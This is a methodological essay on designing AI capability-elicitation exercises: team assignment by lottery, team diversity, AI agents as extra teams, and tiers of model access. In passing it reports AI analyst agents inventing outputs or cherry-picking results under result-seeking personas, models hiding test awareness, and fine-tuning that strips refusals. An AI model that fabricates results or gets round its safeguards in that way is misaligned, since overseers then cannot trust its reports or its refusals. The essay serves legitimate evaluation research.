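Littlewood and Miller treat a method as a series of decisions and show that different decisions are likely to lead to different behaviour. An organiser can apply this by writing down the main decisions behind each candidate method: whether the team may change the model's weights, what the model can do besides write text, how many attempts it gets, and who plans the work. Two teams that differ only in prompt style would make the same decisions on all four.

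*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) summarises when different decisions should reduce common failures. The decisions should be logically unrelated and lead to failures for different reasons, and no method should be superior to the others. The five methods below are reasonable candidates, though the last two columns are expectations that a pilot should check.

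| Method | Problem it may solve | Tasks it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | The model misreads the task or answers too briefly | Those that require running code or finding new information |
| Agent tools | The model can't act or check its work | Those where it misuses tools or loses track of a long job |
| Fine-tuning | The model has an ability that prompts don't bring out | Those with too few good training examples |
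| Larger inference budget (longer reasoning or more attempts) | The model succeeds only occasionally | Those it fails for the same reason every time |
| Expert decomposition of tasks | The model can do each step but plans badly | Those that don't divide into steps or that the expert misunderstands |

Expert decomposition needs a limit on how much the expert may contribute, because a specialist who breaks a hacking task into small enough steps may end up solving it for the model.

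The organiser should give every team the same basic working set-up and specify what each team may add to it. Without this, a team could fail for a reason that has little to do with its method. For example, the prompt team's model might be unable to open the task files. The shared set-up should be as small as possible, because a flaw in it would affect every team.

Every team also needs the same scoring rules. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes between producing answers and scoring them. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation, but the scoring criteria should always be comparable. If teams scored their results differently, part of the spread would come from the scoring.

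### A unit of effort

A comparison between methods depends on how much effort teams put into each one. Comparing a day of prompt-writing with a month of fine-tuning would reveal little about which method suits which tasks. Littlewood and colleagues propose defining a unit of effort for each procedure, such as a number of test cases or hours of an analyst's time, so that the engineers have no preference between one unit of each. They suggest that giving the testers in the railway experiment more time could have made them as effective as the checkers.

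In elicitation, the ceiling also assumes a stated budget, so the simplest unit is a sum of money that covers staff time, computation and model access at fixed prices. Even with equal budgets, fine-tuning may prove much stronger than prompting. The organiser shouldn't then weaken the fine-tuning teams to make the methods perform equally, since that would lower the best score. Keeping the budgets equal is better, although the case for an even split then rests on judgement rather than a theorem.

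A pilot can reveal large imbalances before the main exercise, and UK AISI includes pilot studies in its elicitation checklist. The pilot should use separate tasks so that no team gets extra practice on the main tasks. During the main exercise, the teams' records of the settings they tried will show whether they kept to their methods.

### Six teams and three methods

Suppose an organiser has six teams and wants two each to work on prompt optimisation, agent tools and fine-tuning. There are 90 possible assignments, and the organiser draws one by lot before work begins. If the teams chose for themselves, the most skilled ones might all choose fine-tuning, which would make that method look better than it is. The table gives invented scores on 100 tasks.

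| Method | First team | Second team | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | 48 | 52 | 50 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | 55 | 59 | 57 | 4 |
| Agent tools | 60 | 68 | 64 | 8 |

With only one team per method, the organiser could not tell whether a high score came from a good method or a good team. Here, the organiser can estimate how much skill and noise matter from the gaps between teams with the same method. The variance of a pair of scores is half the squared gap, which gives 8, 8 and 32, or 16 on average. The standard deviation due to skill and noise is therefore about 4 points.

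The three method averages have a variance of 49. Skill and noise would account for about 8 of this, because averaging two teams halves their variance of 16. The remaining 41 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.4 points between methods. In this example, the choice of method seems to matter more than the choice of team.

However, six scores are too few to establish this firmly. Six teams can be divided into three pairs in 15 ways, and the division in the table has the smallest sum of squared gaps between paired scores. If the methods made no difference, random assignment would still produce this division one time in 15, or 6.7% of the time. That is the strongest result this test can give for total scores in this layout. Adding three more teams, one per method, would raise the number of possible divisions to 280.

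The task-by-task results are more informative. The six teams form 15 pairs, three of which share a method. Suppose the two tool teams have 26 missed tasks in common, the two fine-tuning teams have 34, and the four pairs with one team of each kind have 22 on average. The mixed pairs have fewer missed tasks in common than either matched pair, so different tasks seem to be hard for each method. The difference between 26 and 34 also suggests that indifference doesn't hold, though one matched pair per method gives only a rough estimate.

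A lottery also has a one-in-five chance of assigning the two strongest teams the same method. The organiser can rule this out by ranking the teams on a warm-up exercise with a different model, then drawing one team from the top three and one from the bottom three for each method. This leaves 36 possible assignments. It also widens the gap between the two teams using each method, so the analysis should allow for the difference between stronger and weaker teams.

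### Teams forced off their best method

An organiser who assigns methods by lottery might give prompting to a team of fine-tuning specialists. If they do badly because they lack practice, the spread of scores widens for a reason that has little to do with the model. The organiser might then overestimate the headroom, or conclude that prompting works poorly.

Surgeons have the same problem when they compare two operations. The protocol for a trial of shoulder surgery, *All-arthroscopic versus mini-open repair of small or moderate-sized rotator cuff tears*, explains that patients tend to do better with the operation their surgeon has more experience in. A trial will therefore favour the operation its surgeons have practised more. Some medical trials avoid this by having practitioners deliver only the treatment they are expert in and assigning patients to treatments at random.

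In elicitation, that design would let fine-tuning specialists fine-tune and prompt specialists write prompts. But it would mix up method and skill again, since the best teams might all have the same speciality. *A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial* (Cook, Elders and colleagues, 2015) found 43 medical trials of this kind. Only two adjusted their analysis for differences between individual practitioners, and eight assigned practitioners to treatments at random.

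Expertise is also hard to define. In *Surgeons' and methodologists' perceptions of utilising an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design*, an interview study, one participant said that surgeons exaggerate how many operations they have performed, and that some become very good after ten operations while others need forty.

A restricted lottery is a reasonable compromise. Each team takes a short practical test in each method, and the organiser draws only from assignments where every team has passed the test for its method. If two of the six teams can't fine-tune, 36 of the 90 assignments remain. This makes the comparison between methods less reliable, because the fine-tuning teams come from a smaller group, but no team has to learn its method during the exercise.

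The objection also assumes that teams know which method suits them best. In *On (Mis)perceptions of testing effectiveness*, Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2020) had participants use several techniques for finding software faults and then asked which had been most effective. The results did not support the idea that people can identify their own best technique. A repeat of the experiment suggested that participants may have judged each technique by how well they thought they had applied it. Professional elicitation teams may be better judges, but their preferences alone are weak evidence of which method suits them.

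Even when teams choose fairly well, assignment can be the safer policy. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, analyse this for pairs of programs, and the argument carries over to two elicitation teams that need to reach a target score. Let qA be the probability that a team falls short with the better method, and qB the probability with the worse one. If the organiser assigns one team to each method, both fall short with probability qAqB. If each team independently picks the better method with probability α, both fall short with probability (αqA + (1 − α)qB)². Free choice is safer only when

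**α > 1 / (1 + √(qA/qB))**

With invented values of 5% for qA and 50% for qB, letting teams choose their own method would beat assignment only if they picked the better method more than 76% of the time. At 70%, both teams would fall short 3.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% under assignment. If the organiser knew which method was better, giving it to both teams would cut the risk to 0.25%.

The whole benefit of mixing methods can come from insurance against choosing a worse method. Popov and colleagues compared C and Pascal programs that solved the same mathematical problem. Pairs with one program in each language failed together on at least one input in 1.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% for pairs drawn without regard to language. But among pairs in which both programs had faults, 76% of the mixed-language pairs failed together, compared with 60% of the others. The mixed pairs did better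 overall because each included a Pascal program, and Pascal programs were less often faulty, not because the two programs' faults overlapped less. An organiser who sees a good result from mixed methods should therefore check which tasks each team missed before crediting the result to diversity.

The organiser can use a second phase to estimate how much the assigned method lowered each team's score. After recording the first results, the organiser gives every team the same extra time and money to use any method it likes. Suppose a team of fine-tuning specialists scored 48 with prompts and reaches 63 after switching to fine-tuning, while teams that already had their preferred method improve by 5 points on average. About 5 of the specialists' 15 extra points then probably come from the extra time and money, and the other 10 are a rough estimate of how much the unfamiliar method lowered their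 score.

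## Recruiting teams with different tools and disciplines

Two teams assigned the same method will still carry it out with the software and knowledge they already have. An organiser therefore has to choose the teams as well as their methods.

A difference in tools or discipline helps make the spread of teams' scores informative only if it changes which tasks the teams miss. The same difference can change this on one set of tasks but not on another, as happened in Palisade Research's two hacking contests of March 2025.

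### Palisade's two contests

Both were capture-the-flag contests, in which each challenge contains a hidden string of text (the flag) that contestants find by breaking a program or a cipher. Palisade ran the first, AI vs. Humans, with the training company Hack The Box on 14–16 March. Contestants had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), and the prizes totaled $7,500. The second, on 21–26 March, was an AI track within Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box event for which 8,129 human teams registered.

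Palisade expected companies that sell hacking agents to want the publicity, so it invited nine such startups to the first contest. None accepted, and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these startups either serve particular customers or prove themselves in other ways, such as through rankings in programmes that pay for reported software flaws. One of three invited researchers and one of two invited frontier labs accepted. Three individuals and another startup, Alias Robotics of Spain, volunteered without an invitation. When Palisade invited the first contest's entrants to the second, only Alias Robotics returned.

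| Agent | Entered by | Reported design work | First contest, of 20 | Second contest, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Alias Robotics | About 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | Off-the-shelf tool with a prompt | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | A frontier lab | Not given | 19 | – |
| Imperturbable | An individual | 17 hours | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | Not given | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual | Not given | 14 | – |
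| React&Plan | Palisade | Agent from Palisade's earlier research | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | Not given | – | 3 |

Palisade had tried React&Plan on older challenges and set the difficulty of the first contest so that AI would solve about half. React&Plan then solved 70%, and four agents solved 95%, so the forecast based on one team's agent was far too low. Petrov and Volkov credit crowdsourcing for the high scores, but Palisade's own Claude Code entry matched the best outside entry, so the outside teams did not raise the top score in this contest.

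Design time did not explain the scores either. Alias Robotics spent about 500 hours on CAI and the person behind Imperturbable spent 17, yet both solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The 17 hours went mostly into adjusting prompts so that the model would inspect each task carefully, stop guessing at flags and use tools it could handle more easily. They exclude the work other people had put into Claude Code and EnIGMA, the existing agents on which Imperturbable ran. With so few challenges, the test may also have been too easy to separate the two entries.

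The four agents that scored 19 did not miss different tasks. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), the AI teams collectively failed only one challenge, so every agent with 19 must have missed that one. In the terms of the earlier section on common failures, their φ was 1. A startup, a frontier lab, a safety organisation and a lone individual had produced the same list of solved tasks. About 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, which rules out a broken task. What remains is either a limit of the models or a shared shortfall. Hack The Box guesses that the challenge required reading a running program's memory or untangling heavily disguised code, but has confirmed neither. (It also counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19 solves, where Petrov and Volkov list seven agents.)

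A week later, two of the agents that had tied were far apart, with CAI solving 20 of 62 challenges and Palisade's best agent solving five. Palisade's lack of software for external machines, described in the first section, had made no difference on the first contest's local challenges but mattered for about two-thirds of the new ones. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Mayoral-Vilches's team at Alias Robotics improved CAI between the contests, and Palisade's best agent also failed to solve at least 16 of the about 21 challenges that needed no external machine.

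The second contest's scores were 20, 5, 3 and 2. The last three came from one organisation, Palisade, and share a known defect, so for estimating how much teams vary, the four scores are closer to two observations. The Palisade scores are still useful for measuring variation within an organisation. They span 3 points, while the outsider scored at least 15 points higher. But an organisation does not always act as a single team. In the first contest, Palisade's two agents were as far apart as any two in the field.

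The top score was also achieved under a handicap. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that CAI ran for only three hours in each contest. In Cyber Apocalypse, it was 22nd when its team switched it off and 859th by the end. Its 20 solves are therefore a weak guide to what it could have done in the full time, and an organiser could not have learned this from the scores alone.

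Later contests drew far more teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 156 AI-agent teams registered for NeuroGrid, a 72-hour Hack The Box event with 36 challenges, and 120 attempted at least one. Alias Robotics, which had by then rebuilt CAI for long runs, captured 41 of 45 flags. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes a one-person entry that captured 38 by running Claude Code and Codex and telling them to try something new whenever they gave up. A company and an individual again finished close together, but the close scores at the top of the AI field did not mark the limit of what was solvable. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that one human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

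### Real and nominal differences

The contests suggest choosing teams for what they can do that others can't, rather than by type of organisation. The table applies this criterion to the differences an organiser is most likely to see in applications. Its entries are expectations to test, not a ranking from an experiment.

| Difference | Real when | Nominal when |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | One agent can reach a network, read images or run for days and another can't | Two products give the model the same tools under different names |
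| Professional background | People look for weaknesses in different places | Job titles differ but everyone learned from the same public write-ups |
| Domain knowledge | Tasks turn on facts or judgement that the team can add to its tools and prompts | The speciality has no bearing on the tasks |
| Prompting habits | Teams respond differently when the model fails | Wording differs but the model gets the same information and the same chances |
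| Employer, country or team size | It brings different software, training or data | Nothing else about the team differs |

Agent software is the easiest of these to check, because a team can list its agent's capabilities. The list should include details such as time limits and how the agent stores its notes. A list of product names would have missed the one fact that mattered about Palisade's three entries in the second contest, which had three product names.

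Background is harder to judge, but there is some evidence that it changes where people look. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. (A red team attacks a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, to find its weaknesses.) All of the papers on AI teams mentioned an attack on an AI component and none of those on cyber teams did, which is partly circular, since attacking an AI is what puts a paper in the AI group. But the AI teams also reported no scanning, no vulnerability analysis and no conventional exploitation of software. If the tasks involve breaking into a network, a group of machine-learning researchers may never give the model a scanner, while a penetration tester would probably start with one. The organiser should put researchers and testers in separate teams at first, so that this difference shows in the spread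 of scores.

Domain knowledge overlaps with background but can vary within a profession. Two penetration testers may have the same training while only one has worked on industrial control systems, which matters only if the test includes such systems. Organisers can check this by asking applicants which task categories they have worked on, without showing them the tasks.

Even small prompting habits can affect scores. In Project Zero's tests, one added sentence nearly tripled a model's score. The most useful habit to ask about is what a team does after a failure. Some teams run the same prompt again, some read the log and build a missing tool, and some conclude that the model can't do the task. An applicant's records of a past failed task will show this better than its own description of its approach.

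The organiser's instructions can erase teams' different habits. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran simulated attacks in which only the instructions changed. Changing them affected how often the attacks succeeded. A detailed brief that suggests strategies to every team may therefore give them all the same blind spot.

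Applications and interviews can only narrow the field. If every applicant attempts the same tasks in a warm-up exercise on a different model, the organiser can compare which tasks each team failed as well as rank the teams. If a team of chemists and a team of programmers fail the same tasks, choosing both for their variety would be a mistake, at least for tasks of that kind. The warm-up should include every major kind of task in the main exercise, because one with only local challenges would have shown no difference between CAI and Palisade's Claude Code agent.

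Self-selection limits which teams an organiser can recruit. Palisade could choose only among those who wanted to compete, and its prize did not attract the professional firms it had expected. An organiser who needs a penetration-testing firm will probably have to hire one.

### How red-team organisers choose people

AI companies have long recruited outside testers, mostly for red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six early exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first version of Claude. The exercises used three kinds of team: handpicked experts, crowds recruited through work platforms or live events, and language models prompted or trained to attack. The crowds worked under time limits and tended to return to the attacks that succeeded most easily, which could leave complicated risks untested. Experts had more time and explored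 their chosen risks in more depth. A tight time limit can therefore lead the members of even a large and varied crowd to miss the same risks.

Feffer and colleagues turned these findings into a list of questions for organisers about how people qualified for the team, how expertise is distributed among them, how many are insiders, what incentives they have and which blind spots the group may share. An elicitation organiser could use the list almost unchanged, but would also need to ask which blind spots different teams may have in common.

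According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024), OpenAI first decides which open questions and threats matter for a given model, then looks for people who know about them. For GPT-4 it prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and biased pictures. Recruits may also vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. They can be individual specialists, academic groups, specialist companies or members of the public competing for prizes. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and the outsiders then refine or widen them.

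More recent exercises have recruited from a wider pool. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. It enrolled 457 people, who tried to make three language models give harmful food advice, muddle travel plans or reveal film spoilers. The 30 highest scorers went on to an in-person exercise. A related exercise in Singapore covered nine countries and languages. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) studies red-teamers from groups targeted by harmful stereotypes, on the grounds that a team's composition affects which risks get attention.

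The aim throughout is coverage, which Kennedy and colleagues describe as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Coverage and an informative spread both call for varied people, but coverage favours giving them different tasks, while an informative spread requires some shared tasks. For coverage, an organiser might have a biologist test biology and a hacker test hacking. Suppose the biologist gets the model to solve 24 of 30 biology tasks and the hacker gets it to solve 12 of 30 hacking tasks. The 12-task gap may mean that the model is better at biology, that the hacking tasks are harder or that the hacker is worse at elicitation. The organiser can begin to separate these explanations only if both people attempt some of the same tasks.

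Recruiting openly and then picking the 30 top scorers on a qualifier makes sense for finding harms, but people who excel on the same set of tasks may have used similar methods. Someone who scored poorly overall but solved a task nobody else could would do more to make the spread of scores informative. Recruiters would need the qualifier's task-by-task results to find that person, because the overall ranking would miss them.

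OpenAI's newer arrangements include a form of outside testing closer to elicitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of outside work. In independent evaluations, laboratories apply their own methods to a question such as whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. In methodology reviews, outsiders check the company's own work. In expert probing, specialists try realistic problems from their field and rate how much the model would help. OpenAI keeps expert probing separate from red-teaming, which tests safeguards.

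Independent evaluations come closest to separate elicitation, but GPT-5's ranged from long autonomous tasks to laboratory planning, and the account doesn't describe several laboratories attempting the same tasks. Methodology review produces no second score. OpenAI chose it for the fine-tuning tests on its open-weight model gpt-oss because few outside organisations had the infrastructure to repeat them. In expert probing, several people judge one model, but each brings their own scenarios, so two ratings may differ because of the scenario, the expert or the expert's skill with the model.

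An organiser who wants both coverage and an interpretable spread of scores could give every team a common set of tasks and reserve other tasks for specialists. Only scores on the common set would count towards the spread. That set should include tasks from every speciality, or the teams whose field it favours will seem better at elicitation than they are.

### AI agents as extra teams

Human specialists are expensive, and AI agents can do much of the work of an elicitation team. An organiser could run dozens of agents with different software, underlying models or personas (instructions in the prompt about what sort of person to be or what to believe). *PersonaTeaming* (2026) already uses personas to broaden the perspectives in red-teaming. However, it is hard to know whether agents varied in these ways really differ from one another.

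No published study seems to have tested this on elicitation. The closest evidence comes from three 2026 studies in which AI agents analysed data. They follow a design from social science in which many human teams answer the same question using the same dataset, and the teams often disagree. An analyst chooses variables, exclusions and statistical models much as an elicitation team chooses prompts and tools.

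Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested whether different agents work differently. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. They recorded which of 174 possible decisions were used in each statistical model. They then calculated the overlap between pairs of models by dividing the number of decisions used in both by the number used in at least one, so a value of 1 means identical choices.

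| Source of the two statistical models | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| Codex and Codex | 0.70 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 0.55 |
| Claude Code and Claude Code | About 0.45 |
| Human and human | About 0.45 |
| Codex and human | 0.45 |
| Claude Code and human | 0.38 |

Adding Claude Code to a set of Codex analyses would have increased the variety. But Claude Code varied so much from one statistical model to the next that someone who started with it would have gained more variety by running it again than by adding Codex. Human analysts differed from each agent at least as much as the agents differed from each other. This evidence comes from one task and two products, but it is a reason to include some human teams, and to measure how much an agent varies between runs before paying for a second product.

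Different choices did not lead to very different answers. Claude Code fitted 1,058 statistical models in its 20 runs and Codex 359, yet on most outcomes both agents' estimates were close to those of the human teams. Elicitation agents could also write different code and still miss the same tasks, as many of the coding agents did in the repeat of the Knight–Leveson experiment. Overlap in methods is therefore useful for screening, but it matters less than whether teams miss the same tasks.

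Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, varied the underlying model and the persona while keeping the agent software constant. They used three datasets, on red cards in football, the effect of AI help on programmers' speed, and television news and political views. Four models and five personas produced 4,946 runs. Some personas only described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Two others told the agent to look for supporting results, and one of these openly encouraged it to search through analyses until something worked.

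The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most aggressive persona than with the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. Changing the model also changed the results, substantially in two datasets. Bertran and colleagues warn that the models may still share blind spots from their training data, which no comparison among them would reveal.

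Much of the aggressive personas' work was also invalid. An AI auditor, built on one of the four models under test, rejected 53% and 57% of the runs from the two result-seeking personas, compared with 21–23% for the other three. Among other problems, it found runs that invented outputs or did not answer the set question. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them. An organiser who relied on AI teams' own reports could mistake some teams' poor record-keeping for a difference in what they had elicited from the model.

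### What a spread between personas measures

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether the gap between personas depends on the question being studied. They gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, including the immigration question, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Twenty agents per persona worked on each question. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and chose one of the 100 models to report.

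On immigration, the average reports of the two personas differed by 0.020, about 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The difference between the personas shrank to 0.008, which suggests that agents with opposing beliefs could still reach opposing answers when the data contained no real effect.

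According to the logs, the two personas got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as each agent decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose which result to report. In one case, two agents saw essentially the same negative estimate. The agent with anti-immigration views took it as evidence, while the one with pro-immigration views treated it as a distortion to correct. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked.

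Alizadeh and colleagues seem to contradict this. They told their agents to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, and the average estimates hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents. Differences in design could explain some of the disagreement. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt and averaged everything each run produced, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs and looked only at the result each agent selected. Selection can't explain all of the disagreement, because the personas' results in Miao and colleagues' study already differed before the final selection. The agents also ran on different models. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether a stated belief changes what an agent finds.

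When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select results that favoured the hypothesis, however, Claude Code went from declaring support in 2 of 20 runs to 18 of 20, while its estimates stayed much the same. Codex went only from 3 to 5. Claude Code had mostly not specified in advance what would count as support.

A spread between personas is therefore some evidence of the range of answers that the question and the data allow, and stronger evidence of how the instructions affect the answers, but it is weak evidence about immigration. The same applies to elicitation if the score depends on the agent's judgement, for instance when the agent rates how much a model would help a criminal. A sceptical persona and an alarmed one may rate the same output differently.

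When a program checks success, a persona can't inflate an agent's score, because no belief about the model can produce a flag that the model is unable to find. Personas can still distort the spread by making some agents give up. If an organiser tells five agents that the model is weak and they stop early, the shortfalls in their scores are real, but the organiser has caused them, so the spread would exaggerate how much ordinary teams vary.

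A fair test compares how many different tasks each group of agents solves. In an invented example, 20 runs with a neutral prompt together solve 61 of 100 tasks. The organiser then does 20 more runs with the same budget, four for each of five personas. Individual scores now range from 30 to 52 instead of 44 to 52, but together the runs solve only 62 tasks. The personas have widened the spread of scores but barely raised the total solved, so the organiser should not count them as different teams. If the persona runs had together solved 75 tasks, and had done so again on a repeat, the personas would be changing which tasks the agents miss. The same comparison works for different agent software or underlying models, as long as both groups get equal budgets and a program checks every success.

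## Giving teams different levels of access

Varied methods, tools and disciplines don't help if the developer restricts every team in the same way. When a model refuses dangerous requests, teams that can only send it ordinary queries may all record its refusals as failures. Giving some teams more access makes the resulting shortfall show up as a difference between scores.

Levels of access can also be ranked by how much they let a team do to a model, unlike other differences between teams, such as whether their members are chemists or programmers. A team that can both query and fine-tune a model has every option of a team that can only query it. An organiser can therefore look at how scores change as access increases, as well as how far apart they are.

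### The levels

| Level | What it adds | Shortfall it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The team sends prompts and reads answers | (Starting point) |
| Version without safeguards | Answers that the released model refuses or a filter blocks | Refusals that look like inability |
| Visible reasoning and output probabilities | The model's unedited reasoning, and how likely it rated each possible next token | Misread tasks and near misses |
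| Fine-tuning | Further training on the team's own examples | Abilities that prompts don't bring out |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the model, so the team can inspect and alter its internal workings | Causes that don't show in the output |
| Training data | Knowledge of what the model learned from | Relevant abilities nobody thought to test |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort such permissions into black-box, grey-box and white-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. But the first paper puts fine-tuning under white-box access, while the second puts fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box. An organiser should therefore list each team's exact permissions instead of relying on these labels.

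The organiser also has to define the levels so that each one includes everything in the levels below it. Permissions don't always nest this way. A developer could offer fine-tuning while hiding the model's reasoning, in which case neither permission would include the other. Training data doesn't fit this sequence well, because a team can have the data without the weights. Both papers treat it as information about the model, separate from access to the model itself.

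Some increases in access may improve the measurement without raising the score. For example, a team that can see output probabilities can read off how likely the model is to give the right answer, which is less noisy than estimating this from repeated attempts.

Outside evaluators now often get some of these permissions. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, lists the access it had for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which included the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and a guide to OpenAI's Codex toolchain. It does not list fine-tuning or weights. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, argues that outsiders need white-box access too, because a model may recognise a test without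 mentioning it in its reasoning.

### What rising, flat and falling scores imply

Let C₁ be the highest score that teams at the lowest access level could reach within the budget, C₂ the highest at the next level, and so on. Each level adds options and removes none, so these ceilings can't fall as access increases:

**C₁ ≤ C₂ ≤ C₃ ≤ …**

Actual scores can fall, because a team may use its access badly. The table gives invented scores for two models on 100 tasks.

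| Access | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | 30 | 30 |
| No safeguards | 54 | 33 |
| Reasoning and probabilities | 55 | 43 |
| Fine-tuning | 56 | 56 |

The range is 26 points for both models, but the gains came at different levels of access. Almost all of Model A's gain came when its safeguards were removed, so refusals were probably the main problem. Model B still gained 13 points at the last step, so access to its weights might well raise its score again.

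Leaving noise aside, when teams with more access score higher, the difference is the minimum by which the other teams' scores understate what the model can do. For the teams that scored 30, that minimum is 26 points. Those teams may still have done good work, since 30 could be the highest score that ordinary queries allow.

Flat scores are harder to interpret. The teams may have reached the ceiling, or the teams with more access may have used it badly. There may also be an obstacle that more access doesn't remove, such as a missing tool or too few attempts.

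OpenAI found both patterns when it fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to see how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that scores rose substantially on many biology tests. On one of them, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the expert baseline. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a web-browsing tool. They also tested a version trained only to stop refusing, which is the right comparison for separating the effect of safeguards from that of further training.

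In cybersecurity, the model had never refused, and browsing seldom helped. Training on 264 hacking challenges raised its score on a separate professional-level set only slightly, within the margin of error. Yet Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the model would solve 75% of that set with 367 attempts at each challenge. They add that larger training sets and better toolchains might also have raised the scores. So even when greater access barely changes scores, a team with more inference compute can still have a lot of room to improve them.

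Deeper access can also give some indication of what untried prompts would achieve. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that nobody can search every possible input, so the worst behaviour testers find through prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. They compared 11 attacks and found that the success of some attacks that alter the model itself correlates with the success of held-out prompt-based attacks. A high score from a fine-tuning team is therefore a reason to suspect that better prompts exist.

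If a team with more access scores lower than a team with less, it has underperformed. It could have copied the other team's approach, so its score is below the best it could have achieved by at least the gap between the two teams, apart from noise. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the team with less access, because a prompting team that scores below a fine-tuning team might still have done everything that prompting allowed.

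Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) observed such a fall in *AuditBench*. They gave an AI agent 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden traits, such as flattering the user, and asked it to identify each model's trait. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, but in only 22.3% when it also had a tool that altered the model's internal activity to make the model more honest. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. By the argument above, the agent with the tool fell at least 13 percentage points short of what it could have achieved.

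How the agent used its access mattered more than how deep the access went. One black-box tool let the agent give the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. The agent did not use this tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available, and the agent's success rate stayed at about 35%. When a second model wrote a varied set of texts for the tool, the rate rose to 58.0%, the best result in the study. An organiser who sees no gain from an access level should check the logs to see whether the team used it.

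### Separating access from skill, money and information

A developer is likely to give the deepest access to the organisation it trusts most, which may also have the best staff, the largest budget and the most time. If that organisation scores highest, those other advantages may explain the result even if the deeper access didn't help.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Their three proposed access levels combine the first two, from black-box access with minimal information at the lowest level to white-box access with comprehensive information at the highest. These packages could suit a contract between a developer and an evaluator, but in an experiment the organiser could not tell whether the weights or the documents had raised the score.

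Time could have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. If only the team with the weights gets 20 days, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of access.

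As with methods, the remedy is to assign access levels by lottery, among teams that can all use the deepest level and have equal budgets and time. The lottery is more informative for access than for methods because the organiser can predict before the exercise that scores will rise with access. In the earlier example with six teams and three methods, the organiser couldn't predict which method would do best, so even the clearest possible result would occur by chance one time in 15. With six teams and three access levels, the clearest result is that both teams at the top level outscore both in the middle, and both of those outscore both at the bottom. That result matches only one of 90 equally likely assignments, so chance alone would produce it 1.1% of the time.

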